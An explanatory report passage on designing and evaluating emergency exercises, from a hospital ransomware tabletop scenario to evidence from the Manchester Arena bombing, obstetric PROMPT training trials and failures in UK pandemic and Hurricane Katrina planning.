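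| 06:15 | A caller who sounds like the technician says it is safe to turn the switches back on. When the manager rings the technician's usual number, nobody answers. | The manager and the director on call decide whether to believe the caller. | The technician has no deputy, and there is no other way to check who is calling. |
| 11:00 | The IT department expects to restore the backups "some time on Monday". | The director decides whether to cancel Monday's operations. | Nobody has ever restored the whole system, so the estimate is a guess. |

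The facilitator gives each inject only to the player who would receive the news in a real incident. She then asks for a decision within a time limit, for example, "You have five minutes. Do you turn off the red switch?" Chambers and colleagues recommend narrow questions like this, matched to the player's job, because broad ones tend to produce general answers. The telephones can fail at 03:50 whatever the manager decided at 03:32, because either the attackers or the red switch will have disabled the network they use.

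The players cover nearly eight hours of the scenario in two hours, sitting down and wide awake. The exercise therefore cannot show how well a manager makes decisions at the end of a night shift. It also only partly explores the last gap. The players can agree that the time estimate for the backups is a guess, but only a drill can replace it with a measurement.

### From the debrief to the corrections

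The debrief starts as soon as play ends, while people still remember what confused them. Chambers and colleagues also describe a second debrief a few weeks later, when participants have had time to reflect. FEMA adds a separate meeting for the facilitators and evaluators, who may have seen things the players missed.

The evaluators then compare what happened with the plan and look for the cause of each difference. Suppose the night manager waited fifteen minutes for the porter because her card set no time limit. It set none because the planners had assumed, without timing the walk, that a porter could reach any ward in two minutes. If the evaluators stopped at "the manager was too slow", the hospital might send her on a course and leave the card as it was.

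The evaluators put their findings in a draft of the after-action report. In FEMA's process, the participating organisations then meet to discuss the draft and agree on the corrections, each with an owner and a deadline. Somebody then tracks the list until every item is complete. The hospital's list might begin like this:

| Correction | Owner | Deadline | How the hospital checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
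| Add to the card: "If the porter is not back in five minutes, turn off the red switch." | Emergency planner | 2 weeks | Time a manager using the new card |
| Name a deputy for the technician | Head of IT | 1 month | Ring the deputy one night without warning |
| Print every patient's current drug doses each evening | Chief pharmacist | 2 months | Inspect five wards chosen at random |
| Restore all the records to spare computers | Head of IT | 3 months | Have someone from another hospital time it |

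The manager can safely use the red switch without the porter, because reports from two wards already justify it and the porter is only there to guard against a prank caller.

The last column exists because an owner can mark a correction as done without fixing the problem. For example, the head of IT could name a deputy who turns off his phone at night. Many organisations also make a list of corrections and never finish it. According to Legis1, congressional auditors found in 2020 that FEMA had no formal way to track lessons and corrections. Its parent department has since set up a system with deadlines.

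According to the notice in the Federal Register, 253 state, local and tribal governments will spend an estimated 14,458 hours a year on 471 of the programme's forms, or about 31 hours per form. The hospital's ten players would together spend about that long at the table. A small organisation may do better with one page of corrections that somebody checks every month.

### Tests and demonstrations

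An organisation can follow all these steps and still arrange the exercise so that its plan is bound to succeed. Such a demonstration can help teach new staff the plan, but the planners will learn little from it.

Advance notice is one way this happens. If staff know a drill will start at ten on Tuesday, they will charge the radios and reread the card on Monday. The hospital can announce the month and keep the day secret. Complete surprise would be dangerous, because a nurse who believes the records have really failed might delay a treatment. The planners should tell the senior nurses on duty, begin every message with the word "exercise", and agree on a phrase anyone can use to stop the drill. FEMA likewise tells organisers to mark exercise messages clearly and to have a way of stopping the exercise if a real emergency occurs.

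Organisers also tend to pick a date when everyone important can come. If a plan depends on six people, each unavailable 20% of the time, and their absences are independent, all six will be available only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), so an exercise with full attendance rehearses the less likely case. To practise for absences, the facilitator can pick one or two people at random at the start and ask them to watch in silence while their deputies take over.

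Players must also be free to fail. FEMA tells facilitators to remind people at a tabletop that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". Contingency injects can make the results misleading because they give players a second chance. An evaluator who records only that the manager redirected the ambulance will miss that she forgot about it until the facilitator said it was at the door. An organisation that has to send its report to a funder may also be tempted to record only the second attempt.

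Outside evaluators have less reason to be lenient. FEMA wants evaluators who know the subject but says little about their independence, and when staff are short it allows one person to both run and evaluate part of an exercise. The hospital's head of IT knows the most about its backups but has the most to lose if they fail. The hospital could swap evaluators with its neighbour, which would take each a few hours.

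Many evaluations rely on what participants think of the exercise. Mahdi et al. (2023) reviewed 29 studies of disaster exercises and list questionnaires among the most common evaluation methods. In one New York exercise, staff practised evacuating 13 healthy volunteers who played patients, then rated the exercise on a 15-question form. Questionnaires can show whether people feel more confident or, if they include test questions, whether they have learned something. Timing the evacuation would be a better test of whether a hospital can empty a ward in time.

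### Ready-made exercises and language models

Planners can use existing materials instead of writing everything themselves. The US health department's *Exercise Program Topic Collection* (ASPR TRACIE, 2026) lists free templates that hospitals can use, including a ransomware tabletop exercise from the cybersecurity agency CISA.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has done something similar for whole countries with PanPRET-1, a tabletop package for testing national plans against a respiratory disease pandemic. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (2024) describes its use in Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia, and other countries have since taken it up. Armenia drafted a pandemic plan after a workshop in March 2025 and scheduled a test of it for that December, according to WHO's *Exercise PanPRET tabletop simulation exercise* (2025). Uzbekistan drafted its plan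 after workshops in 2024. WHO's *Exercise Pan PRET simulation exercise and pandemic plan finalization workshop* (2026) describes a two-day event in Tashkent where participants ran the exercise and worked on finalising the plan. This is a good arrangement because the people who find a gap can correct the text before they go home.

An exercise package has to suit all its users. Chambers and colleagues point out that wider use may make exercises less realistic, so each user has to adapt the material. WHO designed PanPRET-1 to be customised for this reason. CISA's scenario likewise will not include this hospital's red switch or its neighbour's stroke unit until a planner adds them.

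Language models could help planners write injects. A planner might describe her hospital to a model, ask for thirty injects and keep the six best. Bad suggestions would do little harm, because she would read them all first. She should leave out details such as the location of the switches unless she trusts whoever runs the model, because an emergency plan reveals the hospital's weaknesses.

There is little research on whether such injects expose more gaps than injects written by people. Chambers and colleagues found few studies of any new technology in public-health exercises. In 2024 Jan Vykopal and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reviewed research on tabletops, focusing on cybersecurity teaching, and found that most of the exercises followed a fixed sequence of events whatever the players did. A model could instead write each inject in response to the players' last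 decision, but it might contradict the scenario, for instance by announcing that the oxygen has failed when it hasn't. FEMA already suggests assigning somebody to keep the facts of a large exercise consistent, and that person could approve each message before the players see it.

The best evidence on using language models to play adversaries comes from war games. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than a hundred national-security experts and to language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed in how much force they favoured. When the models simulated a discussion among players, the players agreed far too easily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models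 play the leaders of rival countries, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict.

Both teams used models that are several generations old, and newer models may play their parts better. Until somebody repeats the tests with newer ones, the hospital could let a model play ambulance control, whose replies are mostly routine, and ask someone who has dealt with real ransomware gangs to play the attackers.

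## Does rehearsal improve real responses?

Exercises take the hospital's staff away from patients, so its board may reasonably ask whether the practice would help in a real attack. The hospital can't answer from its own experience. Its planners expect one attack in fifty years, and when it comes, they won't know how the same staff would have coped without practice.

### Why this is hard to measure

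A trial that pooled many hospitals could still give a misleading result. Suppose 200 similar hospitals join a trial in which half hold yearly exercises and half hold none, and each has a 2% chance of an attack every year. Over five years, each group would have about ten attacks. Suppose also that exercises cut the cost of a typical attack from £40 million to £30 million, but that one attack in ten costs £400 million whatever the staff do, because the criminals destroy the backups. Each of these very costly attacks raises its group's average cost per attack by more than £35 million. If the group that held exercises happens to suffer two of them and the other group none, the exercises will seem to have made attacks much more costly.

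Outside a trial, organisations decide whether to rehearse. A hospital that holds exercises every year probably also has better managers and newer computers, so it might have coped better with an emergency anyway. Researchers therefore often ask responders whether their training helped. These answers are easy to collect, but people who gave up a day for an exercise have some motive to think it was worthwhile, and few know what would have happened to their patients without the training.

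Evaluators often judge training at four levels devised by Donald Kirkpatrick: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they then behaved differently at work, and whether results improved. The board cares about the last level, but researchers know much more about the first two.

Challen, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Where is the evidence for emergency planning*, searched for research on health emergency planning published between 1990 and 2010. They judged 1,545 papers relevant or possibly relevant. Of these, 422 were commentaries or editorials, 371 were reports of particular events, and two were randomised trials. Challen and colleagues thought trials were impractical in most of the field. Researchers have since run more trials, including some of checklists, but mostly in simulated emergencies.

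### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber attacked the crowd leaving a concert at the Manchester Arena. He killed 22 people, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises for almost exactly this kind of event, which gave researchers a rare chance to study the effects of rehearsal.

In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise on 22 March, 108 participants, mostly commanders, discussed how to treat about 400 casualties from two simultaneous incidents. In Exercise Socrates, an operations-based exercise a week later, staff worked in real time through a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 simulated casualties. Both exercises used a draft plan that set out in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

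Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed health staff who had responded to the bombing or to two attacks in London that year. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester. Of the 86 respondents, 36 had attended an exercise, including three who had attended one in London. These 36 rated their own training at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 among the other 50. (The researchers mention a four-point scale, although some of their averages are above 4.)

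However, people who had attended an exercise rated their own performance only slightly higher than the others did (4.06 against 3.94), a difference that could easily be chance. In each group, about nine in ten said their role had been clear, and 79% said they had kept to their organisation's plan.

The survey does not support Skryabina and colleagues' conclusion that they had "strong objective evidence" that the exercises had improved the response. Of the 18 comparisons between the groups' ratings, only the one about personal training showed a clear difference. That difference is probably not due to chance, because its p-value of 0.001 is below even the strict threshold for 18 comparisons (0.05 / 18 ≈ 0.003). But it shows only that people who had recently had training rated their training more highly.

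The researchers also relied on what staff said about themselves and did not measure objective outcomes, such as how long patients waited for surgery. Staff chose whether to reply, and no junior doctors replied. Three of the researchers worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England, the agency that supported the exercises, though not on the teams that ran them.

The exercises may still have helped. Some staff who had attended told the researchers that colleagues who had missed the exercises benefited from working alongside them. If attending helps one nurse, and she then helps the nurse beside her, both will report that they coped well, and a comparison between them will show no benefit. A fair test would compare whole hospitals or regions, but no similar region without exercises had a similar bombing.

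When asked directly, 24 of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This is weak evidence that operations-based exercises like Socrates work better, because Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most respondents had treated patients or done other hands-on work, which Socrates had let them practise. Eight people attended both exercises, and Elsa may have made Socrates more useful to them by introducing them to the plan.

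The study also covers only the health service. A public inquiry was much more critical of the police and fire services, which had held exercises for such attacks too.

### Emergencies common enough to count

Childbirth emergencies are easier to study. In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head has emerged but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have only minutes to free it, and pulling too hard can damage the nerves that control the baby's arm. Each midwife sees few cases, but a hospital with 6,000 births a year can expect more than a hundred and can count how many babies are injured.

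In 2000 Southmead Hospital in Bristol began PROMPT (practical obstetric multi-professional training), a one-day course for midwives, obstetricians and other maternity staff to train together. It included 30 minutes of practice at freeing a baby's stuck shoulder during birth. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) compared births at the hospital in 1996–99 with births in 2001–04. Among births with a stuck shoulder, the share of babies injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Shoulder dystocia training improves neonatal outcomes* (2008), which also reports that Draycott had advised the company that makes the training mannequin.

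The improvement lasted. Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues (2016), in *Prevention of brachial plexus injury*, followed the hospital's births up to 2012 and found that nerve injuries alone had fallen from 7.4% of shoulder dystocia cases to 1.3%. Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), in *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, report that the hospital has since gone ten years without a permanent injury of this kind.

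Part of such a fall can come from a change in diagnosis. Trained staff recognise milder cases, which rarely cause injury, so the injury rate per case falls even if no baby is better off. At Southmead, staff recorded shoulder dystocia in 2.04% of births before the training and 3.29% in 2009–12. Nerve injuries per 1,000 births therefore fell by about 70%, from about 1.5 (2.04% × 7.4%) to about 0.4 (3.29% × 1.3%). The fall per case was more than 80%, so most of the improvement was real. *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011) reports a similar fall at another hospital, from 4.0 to 1.4 injuries per 1,000 vaginal births.

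A German hospital's results are less convincing. Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury*, found that Hannover Medical School diagnosed shoulder dystocia almost twice as often after introducing the programme. Nerve injuries fell from 7 in 48 cases to 1 in 23, and permanent ones from one to none. With numbers this small, one more injured baby would have doubled the later injury rate.

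All these studies compare one hospital's results before and after training, so any other change over the same years could explain part of the difference. Hospitals that adopt a programme early also tend to be keen on safety in general. *How to be a very safe maternity unit*, a study of how Southmead works, warns against giving the training all the credit, partly because other hospitals have found it hard to repeat that success. When eight Australian units adopted PROMPT, fewer babies were in poor condition one minute after birth, but there was no improvement at five minutes.

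### The Scottish trial

The developers of PROMPT wanted a stronger test. In *THISTLE*, their plan for one, Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues (2017) note that benefits in small studies often shrink when many hospitals adopt a treatment. They designed a stepped-wedge trial, randomly dividing 12 Scottish maternity units into three groups of four that were to start training six months apart. Every unit would eventually get the programme, because the researchers thought it unethical to withhold it. The staggered start lets researchers compare trained and untrained units in the same months, as well as each unit with its own past.

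They measured the share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth. The score, from 0 to 10, summarises a baby's breathing, pulse, colour, muscle tone and reflexes. Babies with a low score at five minutes have a higher risk of cerebral palsy. In Bristol the share of low scores had roughly halved after training, from 0.87% to 0.45%.

Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 87,204 births in *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*. The share of babies with low Apgar scores rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% after it, or nearly three more babies in every thousand. But low scores were becoming more common over time regardless of training, and births after training came later on average. Once the researchers allowed for this trend, the odds of a low score were 21% lower after training (odds ratio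 0.79). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.01, so the data were compatible with anything from a 37% reduction in the odds to a 1% increase.

The analysis that seemed to show a probable benefit counted each unit as trained from its assigned date, although some units started early, others late, and two not at all. When the researchers used the actual dates, the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22), which is no difference. If the training had worked, using the actual dates should normally have made the benefit larger, because units still waiting to start would no longer have counted as trained. But the analysis by actual dates is less reliable in one respect, since units that started late may have been the ones with the most problems. Neither analysis shows that the training did harm, and together they give little reason to think it helped.

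Papageorgiou and colleagues nevertheless list the trial under "worsened outcomes" in their 2025 review, which is misleading because only the unadjusted figures got worse. Their account of what went wrong is more useful. Some Scottish units left out core parts of the programme, and several left out the shoulder dystocia practice. The researchers could not establish what share of staff each unit had trained, but doubted that it reached the 90–95% associated with good results elsewhere. The Health Foundation, a British charity, reported that Scottish units had trouble releasing staff for training because, unlike English units, they got no insurance discount for it. The trial also measured only Apgar scores, which many factors affect, and not the nerve injuries for which the evidence from Bristol was strongest.

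Papageorgiou and colleagues found improvements in 37 of the 42 studies they reviewed, and they conclude that PROMPT works if hospitals use the original materials, train everyone together and repeat the training each year. They may be right, but these conditions make their conclusion hard to disprove, since almost any failure can be blamed on poor implementation. THISTLE is the better guide to what happens when ordinary, busy units run the programme, which is what a hospital should want to know before buying it.

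The wider evidence is also inconclusive. Cochrane's *The effects of interactive training of healthcare providers*, a 2019 review co-written by several PROMPT researchers, found 11 randomised trials of hospital training for life-threatening emergencies, nine of them concerning mothers and newborns. The trials measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine their results, and they rated most of the evidence as very low certainty. Only one trial measured whether patients who needed resuscitation survived to leave hospital, and it found little or no difference.

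One large trial did find a clear benefit. Hospitals in Nepal introduced a newborn resuscitation package in stages, much as in Scotland. *Effect of a scaled up neonatal resuscitation quality improvement package* reports that deaths from complications during birth fell from 11.0 to 8.0 per 1,000 births, and that the odds of such a death were 21% lower after adjustment, a statistically significant difference. Because this was a quality improvement programme, training alone may not explain the result. There was also more room for improvement than in a country where such deaths are already rare. Limited room for improvement may explain why *Impact of in situ simulation training on quality of postnatal stabilization* records no change in newborn-care teams' skills after four months of frequent simulations, since the teams were already very good.

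Even a modest benefit could justify the cost. Yau, Lenguerrand and colleagues (2021), in *A model-based cost-utility analysis of multi-professional simulation training in obstetric emergencies*, estimated that training every English maternity unit would save more than £1 billion over 30 years. They assumed that every unit would do as well as Southmead and eliminate permanent nerve injuries within 12 years, which the Scottish results make doubtful.

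Their figures also allow a break-even calculation that doesn't need this assumption. England has about 648,000 births a year, and without training about 0.192 babies per 1,000 suffer a permanent injury, or about 124 a year. Legal costs and compensation average £339,000 per injury, or £42 million a year. Training costs about £15.60 per birth, or £10 million a year, so it pays for itself if it prevents about a quarter of these injuries, even if it has no other benefit.

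### Evidence from cyberattacks

No comparable trials seem to exist for cyberattacks, and most of the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The most quoted are from the annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report by IBM, which sells incident-response services. In the 2022 edition, breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at organisations with a response team and a regularly tested plan, and $5.92 million at those with neither. The 2023 edition reported a smaller gap of $1.49 million between organisations that did a lot of planning and testing and those that did little.

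These differences probably overstate the effect of testing. An organisation that has a response team and rehearses is also likely to have better backups and more security staff, and the 2022 comparison can't separate the value of the team from the value of the tests. Simple comparisons can also understate the benefit of a precaution. In 2021 the researchers Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme showed how installing updates or spending more on security can appear to lead to more break-ins, because the organisations that attackers target most have the most reason to do both.

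Insurers and brokers have records of what attacks cost. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan, which sells cyber insurance and advice, compared its clients' answers about their security with their claims. The measure most strongly linked to fewer incidents was hardening, which means setting up computers so that they run only what they need. But a response plan should reduce the cost of attacks that do happen, so the number of incidents is the wrong test of one. The British government's yearly survey of cyber breaches finds that only about a quarter of businesses have a formal response plan. It also asks what breaches cost, but its main reports don't compare losses between businesses that test their plans and those that don't.

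There is better evidence on training meant to prevent attacks, and it is discouraging. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month trial in which about 19,500 staff of a Californian hospital system received simulated fraudulent emails. Staff randomly assigned to get training after clicking on one were less likely to fall for later ones, but by less than two percentage points. Spotting a fraud among hundreds of genuine emails is a different task from following instructions on a card once the records have stopped working, so the trial is weak evidence about whether rehearsal would help the night manager.

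An insurer could test whether exercises help by offering a free tabletop exercise to a random half of its clients. If it had 10,000 clients, each with a 2% yearly chance of a serious attack, it could expect about 100 attacks in each half within a year. It would then compare the two halves' claims, including those of clients who declined the exercise. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because better-run organisations are more likely to rehearse.

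### How rehearsal might help

The Manchester interviews are weak evidence of how much exercises help, but they are useful for working out how they help. Skryabina and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had responded to the bombing, 13 of whom had attended an exercise.

Some interviewees had learned their own role. One panicked for a couple of minutes, found an action card, and then "fell into training mode", setting up the control room and switching on its phones and computers. This fits the checklist trials, where a card mainly helped people remember steps they already knew how to carry out.

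Others trusted their colleagues more. In a large hospital, many of the people who must work together in a disaster have never met. One interviewee arrived that night, saw people from Exercise Socrates, and recalled that they looked at each other and thought, "okay, we've done this."

Exercises also exposed faults in time to fix them. Staff had found and corrected some simple problems with the supply of blood, so they did not have to deal with them during the real emergency. Another interviewee had learned to keep operating-theatre space free for patients with head injuries, and believed that doing so on the night saved lives.

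The last effect was on whether anyone used the plan. The plan for distributing casualties was still a draft in May, but health leaders decided on the night to follow it. An interviewee said they would not have done so without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Because the plan already gave each hospital a number of patients, ambulance controllers did not have to call each one to ask if it had room. This is the study's most persuasive evidence because it concerns a particular decision that changed what the whole region did, but it still depends on one person's account of what would have happened otherwise.

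The hospital loses the benefit of training a nurse when she forgets her role or leaves for another job. A corrected fault stays corrected until somebody changes the system, and the correction also helps staff who have never attended an exercise. If the hospital's tabletop exercise leads the planners to add a time limit for the porter to the night manager's card, every later manager benefits. With a small budget, the hospital should therefore put finding and fixing faults first.

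Confidence in a plan helps only if the plan is sound. The residents of Unosumai had practised going to the disaster prevention centre, and many died there. Staff also need supplies to use their skills. *Effects of emergency obstetric care training on maternal and perinatal outcomes* cites a study in which training improved staff's knowledge and skills but not their care of women with complications, because trained staff left and medicines ran short.

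### How quickly skills fade

The Socrates exercise took place 54 days before the bombing, and several interviewees said it helped that the exercise was still fresh in their minds. The interviewee who had panicked did not know whether the training would have worked as well after six months.

Knowledge gained in emergency training may fade. *Efficacy of educational interventions on improving medical emergency readiness* reports on a one-day course for rural maternity staff in Australia. Before the course, 25% of them knew how to manage eclampsia, a dangerous complication that causes seizures. The share rose to 59% just after the course and fell to 41% six months later. It was 61% after a year, but only 90 people answered that follow-up, compared with 294 before the course, so the later rise may reflect a change in who answered.

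A Dutch trial called TOSTI found that a single day of team training at a simulation centre did not reduce complications overall. Injuries to babies from shoulder dystocia halved, though the confidence interval (0.25 to 0.99) only just excluded no effect. Trained teams also gave more large blood transfusions and did more major procedures to stop bleeding after birth. The researchers regarded this as the more active treatment they had taught, not as harm, and left severe bleeding out of their cost-effectiveness calculation, a choice that favoured the training.

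The trial did not compare different numbers of refresher sessions, so these estimates come from a model. In the model, the benefit of training began to fade after about three months. One refresher at the hospital, six months after the course, would prevent about 8 bad outcomes per 1,000 births compared with no training. Three refreshers, at three, six and nine months, would prevent about 11.

In 2019 Robert Anderson and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned health workers to practise chest compressions on a mannequin at work every one, three, six or twelve months. A year later, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% in the three-, six- and twelve-month groups. However, only 26 people in the monthly group finished the trial, against 46 to 48 in each of the others, and those who stayed may have been the keenest.

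A simple model shows what this means for the night manager. An attack can come at any time, so what matters is her average skill between practices, not her skill on the day of the exercise. Suppose she has a 90% chance of carrying out the card correctly just after practising, and that this chance halves every six months. If she practises every T months, her average chance is

0.9 × (1 − 2^(−T/6)) / (0.693 × T/6)

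This comes to 49% with one practice a year, 65% with two, 76% with four, and 85% with twelve. Each additional session adds less than the one before. The halving time is a guess. The card should slow the decline because she can read the steps, and a skill that fades more slowly would need less practice.

The sessions can also be very short. The hospital cannot hold a three-hour tabletop exercise every month, but at the start of a night shift the manager could spend two minutes finding the card, pointing to the two switches and opening the cabinet where the radios are. Because twelve managers share the night shifts, the planners would need to keep a list of who has practised, or some could go months without practising.

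## Why plans and exercises fail

A night manager who practises every month will soon learn to follow her card quickly. Suppose the records stop one Sunday because the software's supplier has sent out a faulty update. Two wards report the problem, and she turns off both switches within minutes, as she has practised. Her practice has made the failure last longer, because the supplier has a repair ready but cannot send it until the technician has driven in, found the cause and reconnected the hospital.

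Organisations with far larger budgets have made comparable mistakes, often after years of planning and rehearsal.

### Preparing for the wrong emergency

From 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, British officials ranked an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2019 risk assessment had one worst-case scenario for influenza, with 820,000 deaths, and one for any other new infectious disease, with 200 deaths. Officials had based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which barely reached Britain. They had no scenario for a new disease other than influenza that spread as widely, such as Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

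The two scenarios led to very different plans. For a small outbreak, officials meant to test patients, trace their contacts and isolate them, and they had the staff and laboratories to do so for a few hundred people at most. For a pandemic, they assumed in their 2011 strategy that the virus would spread. They also assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die, which for 67 million people is up to 837,500 deaths. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy almost at once.

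Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that assuming the disease could not be stopped was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible because he had been in office for 18 months without having it re-examined. But he was probably right, because the same strategy would have offered no way to slow a severe influenza either. Planning for influenza did further damage because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, planners had not expected people without symptoms to pass on the disease.

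Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit, defended the government's approach by telling the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff could not have managed several pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already appeared in the previous twenty years. Hammond's point about staff capacity is more reasonable, but planning for one more scenario, a disease like SARS that spread as easily as influenza, would have covered much of the gap.

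Two exercises in 2016 could have prompted officials to ask how to halt a new disease on the scale of a pandemic. In Exercise Alice, in February, health officials discussed a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts, and debated whether to quarantine people. In October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The organisers set Cygnus in the pandemic's seventh week, when the virus was already everywhere, so the players could not practise stopping it. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or its public health agency compared the two exercises and asked that question.

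After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used them against Covid-19 within weeks in 2020. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that Jeremy Hunt, Matt Hancock's predecessor as health secretary, thought Britain might have avoided its first lockdown by learning from abroad. That is hard to verify, because the countries differ in many other ways.

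The next large British exercise, Pegasus, took place in the autumn of 2025. UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a ministerial statement, describes it as the largest pandemic simulation in UK history, with every government department taking part. According to The Telegraph (2025), the players faced an enterovirus instead of influenza, and it caused breathing failure, brain swelling and occasionally paralysis in children and teenagers. A disease of the young would have shown whether planners had relied too much on their experience of Covid-19, which mostly killed old people.

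Officials used early findings from Pegasus in a new strategy that replaced the 2011 one, according to the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. National Health Executive lists plans for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory chemicals, and common data standards. These capabilities would help against many diseases, and most of them were missing in 2020. However, the UK Government notes that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out who would do what. The health service has been working on a separate response plan, according to Marsh's paper for NHS England's board, *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*.

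### Lessons that nobody acts on

The report on Exercise Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons. Hallett found that 14 of them were still incomplete in June 2020. Exercise Alice had produced 12 actions, which the health department never assigned to anyone. One was to write a short paper on how South Korea had handled MERS, and nobody completed it.

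The main excuse was competing work. Ministers had set up a board to correct the faults that Cygnus exposed and given it a 2018 deadline. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the government was moving staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and taught officials how medicines reach the country. Hallett accepted some of these benefits but concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. One official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had drawn staff away from other work, so corrections that wait for a quiet year may never be made.

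In July 2004 FEMA and the state of Louisiana gathered officials from about 50 organisations in Baton Rouge for a five-day exercise. In the scenario, Hurricane Pam pushed water over the levees of New Orleans, and consultants estimated that more than 60,000 people would die. The participants drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, and intended to finish them in later workshops. Senate investigators found that FEMA had put off one workshop because it lacked about $15,000 for travel. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005, the plans were still unfinished. Buses did not reach the Superdome stadium in large numbers for about three days, while thousands of people waited there in the heat.

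Defenders of the exercise point out that rescuers used parts of the draft. They left people on patches of high ground and went back for more, which probably saved lives. But nobody had settled who would collect those people, and some waited many hours without food or water. Louisiana did correct another fault in the same period. A real storm, Ivan, had caused huge traffic jams in September 2004, so the state redesigned its scheme for running all motorway lanes away from the coast. More than a million people left before Katrina. The state may have corrected the traffic scheme but not the lack of buses because drivers had sat in the jams and complained about them, whereas only officials had seen the bus problem in the Pam exercise.

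The health service in Manchester rehearsed a bombing two months before the Arena attack, and staff felt it had helped. The police and fire services had also rehearsed, but some of the problems from their training recurred on the night. In May 2016 they held Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock terrorist attack on a shopping centre. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* reports that the exercise overwhelmed the force duty officer, the inspector who runs the first stage of the police response. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that inspectors warned the force six months before the bombing that it relied too heavily on this one person.

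On 22 May 2017, 26 minutes after the explosion at Manchester Arena, the duty officer was struggling to fill all his roles, and colleagues could hardly reach him by phone. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, concluded that the officer "simply had too much to do". Fire crews, who had also been late in the exercise, took more than two hours to reach the Arena, according to evidence in The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. The fire chief later called their response "wholly inadequate" in Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*.

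Saunders published his findings on the emergency response in November 2022, as Volume 2 of the inquiry's report. ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry* summarises his finding that many of the failures had already happened in exercises or real emergencies. The clearest example involved JESIP, a national programme meant to help the police, fire and ambulance services work together. According to IFSEC Global, commanders should have met in one place or at least stayed in contact, but did neither.

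The duty officer denied being overwhelmed. He told the inquiry that he had deliberately kept information from the other services because he feared they would not send key responders into the room where the bomb had gone off. Saunders still judged that he had been overburdened. A lack of practice was not to blame either, since the police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the previous two years. Professional Security reports that the force has since introduced a shared radio channel and placed a liaison officer beside the duty officer. Neither change seems to need new technology or much money, so the force could probably have made both after the 2016 exercise.

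Supporters of exercises can fairly reply that these ones worked, because they found the faults. But recording a fault can also give false comfort. When Hancock became health secretary, his officials told him about Cygnus and the board dealing with it. He later told the inquiry, "I found that reassuring."

### Plans written to reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations write some plans, which he calls "fantasy documents", mainly to convince others that they have a danger under control. These plans typically concern events that nobody has successfully dealt with before, so planners borrow figures from smaller or different events. They may sincerely believe what they write.

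One of Clarke's cases is the oil trade in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, which ran the oil terminal there for a group of oil companies, had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels. Its planners expected crews to arrive within about five hours and recover around half of the oil at sea, a share nobody had ever come close to recovering from a large spill in open water. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled roughly 250,000 barrels. The barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, and the first crews took about fourteen hours to arrive. Although the sea stayed calm for the first few days, crews probably recovered around a tenth of the oil.

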